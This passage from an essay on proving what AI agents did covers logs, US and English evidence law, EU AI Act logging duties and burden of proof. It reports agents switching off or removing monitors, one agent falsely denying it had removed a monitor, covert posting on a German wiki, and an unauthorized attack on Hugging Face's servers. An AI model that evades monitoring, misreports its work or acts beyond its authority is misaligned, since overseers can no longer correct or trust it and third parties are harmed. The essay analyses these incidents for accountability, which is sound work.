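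In the second case, the agent's account was false. The best evidence against it would be the code, because a programmer can compare the versions before and after the change and see that the monitor is gone. This kind of record is valuable because it does not depend on the agent's account.

It is still unclear why the agent made the denial. It may have meant to deceive the programmer, or it may have left out the monitor while copying without noticing. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for either agent's behaviour and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

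OpenAI reported several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off. These are more troubling for an investigator than the false denial, because a programmer can check a denial against the code, but a monitor that is off records nothing about what happened next. Muruaga's gateway, which refuses actions it cannot record, would help unless the agent could bypass it or change its settings.

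### Deleted messages on a German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents left records on a website that OpenAI did not run. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Somebody had deleted pages of the agents' posts, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

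The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour within weeks. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about the episode for weeks and that the events closely resembled those leading up to the Hugging Face attack.

The wiki's edit history was an independent record that preserved posts no longer visible on the site. A wiki's history usually identifies an editor only by account name or network address, so OpenAI's acknowledgement matters as evidence of whose agents wrote the posts, though it came only after outsiders had published them.

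An independent record is of little use to an investigator who does not know there was an incident. Kidd's passes survived in an archive he did not control, and his lawyers knew the passes existed and had some idea whom to ask. Nobody outside OpenAI had a similar reason to look at a dormant German wiki.

Records can also fail to reach the right people inside a company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The evidence existed more than a month before the attack, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

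### What still rested on OpenAI's word

Investigators knew most where records from different owners overlapped. Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts both covered the attack, and the wiki's history covered the posts. The public facts about the two monitoring cases came from OpenAI alone. The company had little reason to invent such embarrassing accounts, so they are probably accurate, but outsiders cannot tell from them how many similar cases OpenAI looked for or missed.

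Readers had to rely most on a company's word when it said that something had not happened. For example, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had no impact on its customers' data. It also said it had found no evidence that any other job had run the tampered program its agents planted in its package store. Both statements may be true, but checking them would require complete logs of systems that METR had no permission to examine.

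Better logs would not have changed the conclusion about the agent's authority in the Hugging Face case, because no reasonable reading of an instruction to attack one test program covers another company's servers. In the chat-app case, even a perfect log would not have helped settle the dispute. Most disputes between a company and its customers will probably be more like the chat-app case.

### Evidence in the agents' favour

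None of these records established that an agent had stayed within its authority. These cases are weak evidence of how often records could do so, because incidents become public when something has gone wrong. A company would rarely have a reason to announce that a log showed its agent had done nothing improper.

Some of the evidence did favor the agents on narrower points. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that "Every destructive cloud API call the agent made, it made with DryRun=True". With this setting, a cloud service simulates an action without carrying it out. METR separately found that an agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way. Both findings are good evidence that at least some agents were avoiding damage.

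They are not evidence that the agents had permission to be there. Carreira's remark also covers only one kind of action. OpenAI's report describes agents changing a private code repository and starting new workloads on Hugging Face's systems, and these actions were not simulated.

The records help OpenAI in a similarly limited way. METR had evidence that all or nearly all the attackers had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, whose instructions restricted them to the specified flaw. This supports OpenAI's statement that it did not intend the attack. METR's scope did not include whether OpenAI had taken enough care to prevent it.

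METR briefly mentions an agent that came across another agent's activity against Hugging Face, judged it malicious and decided to stay out. This agent has the best claim to be cleared, and its transcript is good evidence of that decision. But an investigator would need a complete transcript to show that it stayed out for the rest of its run, and most of the transcripts METR received had small gaps.

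## Who holds the records and who must prove the case

METR could study OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave it access. A customer with a complaint, or a company defending itself, may have to get the records from someone who doesn't want to hand them over. William Kidd gave his French passes to Bellomont, an investor with his own reputation to protect, and nobody produced them at Kidd's trial.

Lawyers ask several separate questions about a record. The lease company could lose on any of them, even if its agent did nothing wrong.

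| Issue | What it settles | How the company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Who holds the record | The agent's supplier holds the log and deletes it after 30 days |
| Access | Who can make the holder hand it over | The supplier is abroad and refuses |
| Admissibility | Whether the court will consider the record at all | Nobody can explain which system produced the log |
| Weight | How far the record persuades the court | The log is genuine, but the agent's own software wrote it |
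| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence leaves the question open | No grant survives for one email, and the company had to prove there was one |

A hash chain can make a log stronger evidence, but a supplier can still withhold the log, and the chain does not determine who loses when an entry is missing.

### Getting a log into an American court

In a US federal court, the party offering a record must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. An engineer from the lease company could explain how the agent's software writes the log and where the file came from.

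Two rules added in 2017 let the company use a written certificate instead of a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) applies to copied data, and the certificate usually confirms that the copy has the same hash as the original. The company must give the other side advance notice and a chance to object.

Neither certificate proves that the log is true, because an exact copy of a false log also has a matching hash. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says that a certificate under Rule 902(13) "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". It also notes that the threshold for authenticity is much lower than the threshold for reliability.

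Part of Rule 901 blurs this distinction, because it lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system behind it "produces an accurate result". According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a committee memo of October 2025 warned that abolishing that provision could make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

American courts also restrict hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that it is true. They do so because the other side can't cross-examine an absent speaker. The restriction applies to statements by people, so courts have generally not treated fully automatic records, such as a mail server's timestamp, as hearsay. The Advisory Committee thinks the restriction probably doesn't apply to AI output either, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

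Many business records contain people's statements. Rule 803(6) admits them if someone with knowledge made the record at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business, unless the other side shows that the source or method was untrustworthy. A manager's approval entered before the email went out should qualify, but an explanation written after the complaint arrived probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected a railway's record of an interview with a train driver about an accident because the record's main use was in litigation, not in running trains.

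An agent's own messages are harder to classify. A log entry such as "Adams confirmed that she wants the lease" comes from a machine, but it reports what a person supposedly told the machine. A court would have good reason to trust that entry less than the mail gateway's record of the delivery.

### When electronic evidence disappears

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only to electronic evidence that a party should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit and lost by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If nothing can replace the evidence and the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party.

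Suppose the lease company loses its authorization server's log a week after the other side complains. If the company deleted the log to hide a missing grant, the judge can tell the jury to assume there was no grant. If an engineer lost the log through carelessness, the jury can hear about the loss, but the judge cannot give that instruction.

The rule doesn't apply if the company never recorded grants, because it had no such records to lose. A company that kept good records and then destroyed some can therefore be worse off than one that kept none.

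### A proposed rule for AI evidence

The Advisory Committee has spent three years considering whether evidence produced by AI needs its own rules. It published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert witness, if a person would have to qualify as an expert to give the same conclusion. The committee's example is a program that determines how similar two works of art are. The party would have to show that the conclusion rested on sufficient data and that the methods were reliable and reliably applied.

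The rule would seldom affect action records, because an entry recording that an agent emailed Baker at 14:05 is not an expert conclusion. The rule could affect conclusions that an AI model draws from those records. METR had a model classify the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and a company might similarly offer as evidence a model's finding that all 10,000 of its agent's emails were within the authority the agent had been granted.

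Commenters disagreed about whether such a finding should always need a human expert to support it. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's revised draft ordinarily requires an expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under its note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result. They would also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access the system. These are good questions to ask about an AI that judges an agent's conduct, whether or not the rule takes effect.

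Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised draft forward, and planned to consult technical experts first. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the process, sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, published by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

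The committee is also keeping in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated a log would first have to produce evidence of the fabrication. The side offering the log would then have to show that the log was more likely authentic than not, a stricter test than the usual one. The committee saw no immediate need for the rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with AI fakes.

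The draft could apply to transcripts like those OpenAI's agents falsified. But the evidence of falsification was in OpenAI's own files. An outsider without access to such files might never have enough evidence to make the company prove that its log is authentic.

### When a court believes the computer

In England, the Post Office scandal arose because courts made the opposite error and believed records that were wrong. Criminal courts in England and Wales currently presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly.

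The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting. The Ministry of Justice has acknowledged that courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions at once.

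The accused had to show what was wrong with a system they could not examine. The Post Office could examine it through Fujitsu but, Computer Weekly reported, had no similar responsibility to reveal what might be unreliable about it.

Tamper-evident records would have given the sub-postmasters only partial protection. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, and outside checkpoints might have exposed such changes. But the checkpoints would not have exposed a figure that the software miscalculated before recording it. A prosecutor could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had altered the record, even though the figure was wrong.

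An agent's log could mislead a court in the same way. If an employee and an agent share an account and the software labels the agent's emails with the employee's name, even an unaltered log would wrongly implicate the employee. The employee might have no way to inspect the software.

### Attempts to change the English presumption

The House of Lords debated the presumption twice in early 2026. In February, peers considered restoring section 69. One speaker, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), called the presumption "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof".

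On 10 March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly. Parallel Parliament records that her amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had met the minister and believed she would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

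Arbuthnot also reported that the minister had told him French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Criminal courts in those countries still function, which is some evidence that England could demand more of digital evidence.

*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) were made in June and mostly took effect on 5 October. Their changes on case management, starting prosecutions and helping witnesses include no new test for computer evidence.

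In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to the presumption about computers, the committee's rules could require earlier disclosure but could not abolish the presumption.

One can reasonably argue that disclosure matters more than the presumption. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government attributed the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and thought that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024) also favours a deterrent against concealing evidence that the defence may not know exists.

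But a right to ask does little for a defendant who doesn't know what to ask for. In the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system". Changing the presumption would give the party with access a reason to let the other side examine the system, since it would otherwise risk being unable to use the evidence.

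So much evidence involves computers that demanding full proof for every computer record would be excessive. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project, proposed matching the scrutiny to the system's complexity, from the least for rule-based systems to the most for complex AI that works with probabilities. An agent's log contains output from both kinds of system, because a rule-based program records each tool call and also copies the AI model's messages. A court could readily accept the logged time of an email and still require independent proof of the agent's statement that it had permission to send it.

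### What EU law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act regulates logs directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, mostly where it affects safety. An agent that emails a lawyer about a lease or buys shoes would not normally be high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
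|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. A deployer whose supplier stores the logs may not control them, so it needs a contract that entitles it to copies.

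In England, a party usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. A company could keep its log for the six-month minimum in the AI Act and still have deleted it years before anybody sued.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, and Sharif's March draft for an agent log format still used that date. A 2026 amendment postponed them. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

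Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. The article does not require hash chains, outside checkpoints or a record of each grant. Article 21 lets regulators demand the logs a provider controls. Someone harmed by an agent has no equivalent right under these articles and would have to ask a court for the logs.

Technical standards will supply more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting logging guidance in September 2026. Once the European Commission lists a finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. An international standard does not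 have that effect unless European standards bodies adopt it.

Even finished standards may not settle disputes about authority. The documents Zhao read describe what a system should record, but not which records would prove a particular claim. A high-risk agent could produce every log the Act requires and still leave a court unsure whether a person had approved an email's recipient.

### Who should lose when the record is silent

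An auditor can call a claim undecidable, but a court has to find for one side. In most civil cases the person bringing the claim must prove it, so a lack of evidence in the records usually helps the defendant.

The main reason to put the burden of proof on the operator, the company running the agent, is that it decided what to record. In the lease dispute, the company could have logged its approvals with little effort, while the other side had no way to log them. And if missing records always help the operator, it has a reason to log less.

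Courts have long held missing evidence against the person responsible for its absence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as one of the finest quality. The goldsmith could have ended the uncertainty by bringing the jewel to court.

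But the goldsmith undoubtedly had the jewel, whereas an operator may be accused over an email that never existed. No log can rule out an unrecorded route, so an operator who had to disprove every possibility would lose to anyone who made an accusation.

Records also disappear by accident. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a software bug in the English courts service that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost. The operator may also lack the records because its supplier holds them, or because an official does, as with Kidd's passes. A rule that always counted a failure to produce records against the accused would have made Kidd's position worse.

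A fairer rule for civil cases would make each party answer for the records it could reasonably have kept.

1. The person complaining produces some evidence of a particular act, such as a copy of the lease that arrived in a newspaper's inbox from the agent's account.
2. The operator produces the grant for that act. If it has none and could reasonably have kept one, the court treats the act as unauthorised.
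3. If the operator also claims that its agent did nothing else, it produces independent records covering the agent's normal routes. The other side then needs a specific reason to suspect another route.
4. A party that lost a record through no fault of its own can rely on other evidence, such as the recipient's mailbox.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to defective products, including software. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to private property, so a business that lost a confidential lease could not use it. But it shows that a court can shift the burden of proof without requiring the defendant to disprove every accusation.

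The weakest part of this rule is its first step. A person who suspects that an agent leaked their file may not have a copy of the email, and cannot get one without the operator's logs. If the suspicion is reasonable, courts would have to order the operator to disclose a limited set of records, perhaps the mail gateway's list of recipients for one week. That would burden some innocent operators, but it is better than asking a person to identify an email that only the operator could have seen.

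Criminal trials need a different rule. If prosecutors accuse a manager of using an agent to leak documents, a gap in the log should not help convict the manager, even if the company is to blame for the gap. The prosecution has to prove its case, and Horizon is a good reason to make it prove the log is reliable too.

Prize courts put the burden of proof on the captured ship's owner, but this was tolerable only because the courts took the ship's papers from the captor and questioned the ship's crew themselves. An AI agent's operator usually holds the logs itself until someone sues, so there is much less reason to put the whole burden of proof on the other side.

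### The case against recording everything

If missing records count against an operator, the operator has a reason to record everything. A full log of an agent that handles personnel matters might reveal employees' illnesses, salaries and complaints about their managers. It would be valuable to thieves and to an employer who wanted to watch its staff.

European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask a company to delete their data, though the company can keep what it needs for a legal claim. That exception doesn't justify keeping every message indefinitely in case someone sues.

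Sharif's draft deals with this by recording hashes instead of the data. For each tool call, the log contains the tool's name and a hash of all the details sent to it. The draft also recommends identifying a person who intervenes by a role or pseudonym. Sharif calls this privacy by design, but it weakens the log as evidence. An investigator can't learn from the hash who received the lease, and could test a guess only by reconstructing every detail of the call exactly, including the text of the message.

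Hashes do not fully protect privacy either. Someone with the log could hash likely inputs until one matched, which is easy when a call contains only something short and predictable, such as an employee number.

The company would do better to follow Zhao's advice and keep only the fields that a verdict depends on, with the recipient in readable form. It could keep these fields for as long as someone might sue and delete the message text after a few months. If a dispute began, it would suspend deletion of the records concerned.

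Storing a log is cheap, but securing it, searching it and paying lawyers to review it in a lawsuit cost more. A small business might reasonably decide that an agent that sorts its photographs needs no detailed log. Detailed logs are easiest to justify for payments, confidential files and deletions, where one wrong act can cost far more than years of logging.

Operators can also record gaps in their records. Under Sharif's draft, if a crash prevents the software from writing an entry, the software must add one describing the gap when it restarts. Because the agent's own software writes this entry, it is weak evidence of what happened during the gap. But an operator who sees it knows to copy the mail gateway's log for those minutes before that log expires.

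### Judging each act while the evidence is fresh

A prize court judged every capture that came before it, including those nobody thought suspicious. Most companies would examine their agent's authority only after something had gone wrong, but they could routinely check it for the most important acts.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are payments, deletions or emails with confidential files. Someone outside the team that runs the agent could compare each of the 20 with its grant of authority and with an independent record, such as the bank's or the mail gateway's. At three minutes each, the checks would take an hour a day. The reviewer would record any missing grant as a finding and ask about it the next morning.

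Reviewing an agent's actions promptly makes several hard questions easier to answer, because an investigator might have none of the same evidence after a year. Early on, the manager still remembers what "tidy up the folder" meant, the authorization server still has its log of withdrawn permissions, and someone can look at the roof before paying the roofer's next bill. The provider may also not have replaced the model yet.

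It also produces evidence of good conduct, which incident investigations seldom do. A company with a year of daily findings could show that independent reviewers had checked thousands of important acts against their grants. American courts would be more likely to accept such findings as business records than they would a report written after a complaint.

Reviewing a sample of the remaining actions would catch repeated mistakes more reliably than isolated ones. If an agent sends 1,000 routine emails a month and five exceed its permission, a random sample of 100 has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If this continues for six months, with a new sample each month, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. But if the agent sends a single forbidden email, that month's sample has a 10 per cent chance of including it.

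The comparison with prize courts fails when an act is irreversible. A court could return a ship to her owner, but a company can't make a lease confidential again after a newspaper has seen it. Companies can sometimes delay an act's effect, for example by holding a large payment until the reviewer has seen it or keeping deleted files recoverable for a week. Where delay is impossible, approval has to come before the act, and later review can only limit the damage and prevent a repetition.

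A reviewer who finds all 20 acts in order every day may also start to approve them without looking, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands placed among routine requests. Planting an occasional false entry would show whether the reviewer was still paying attention.

A reviewer paid by the company will not satisfy everyone outside it. Prize judges had the same weakness, since they served the ruler who had licensed the captors and often took a share of the prize. The lease company's daily approval should therefore not bind the other side. The other side could still call the reviewer as a witness and ask what was compared, which it could not do with the agent.
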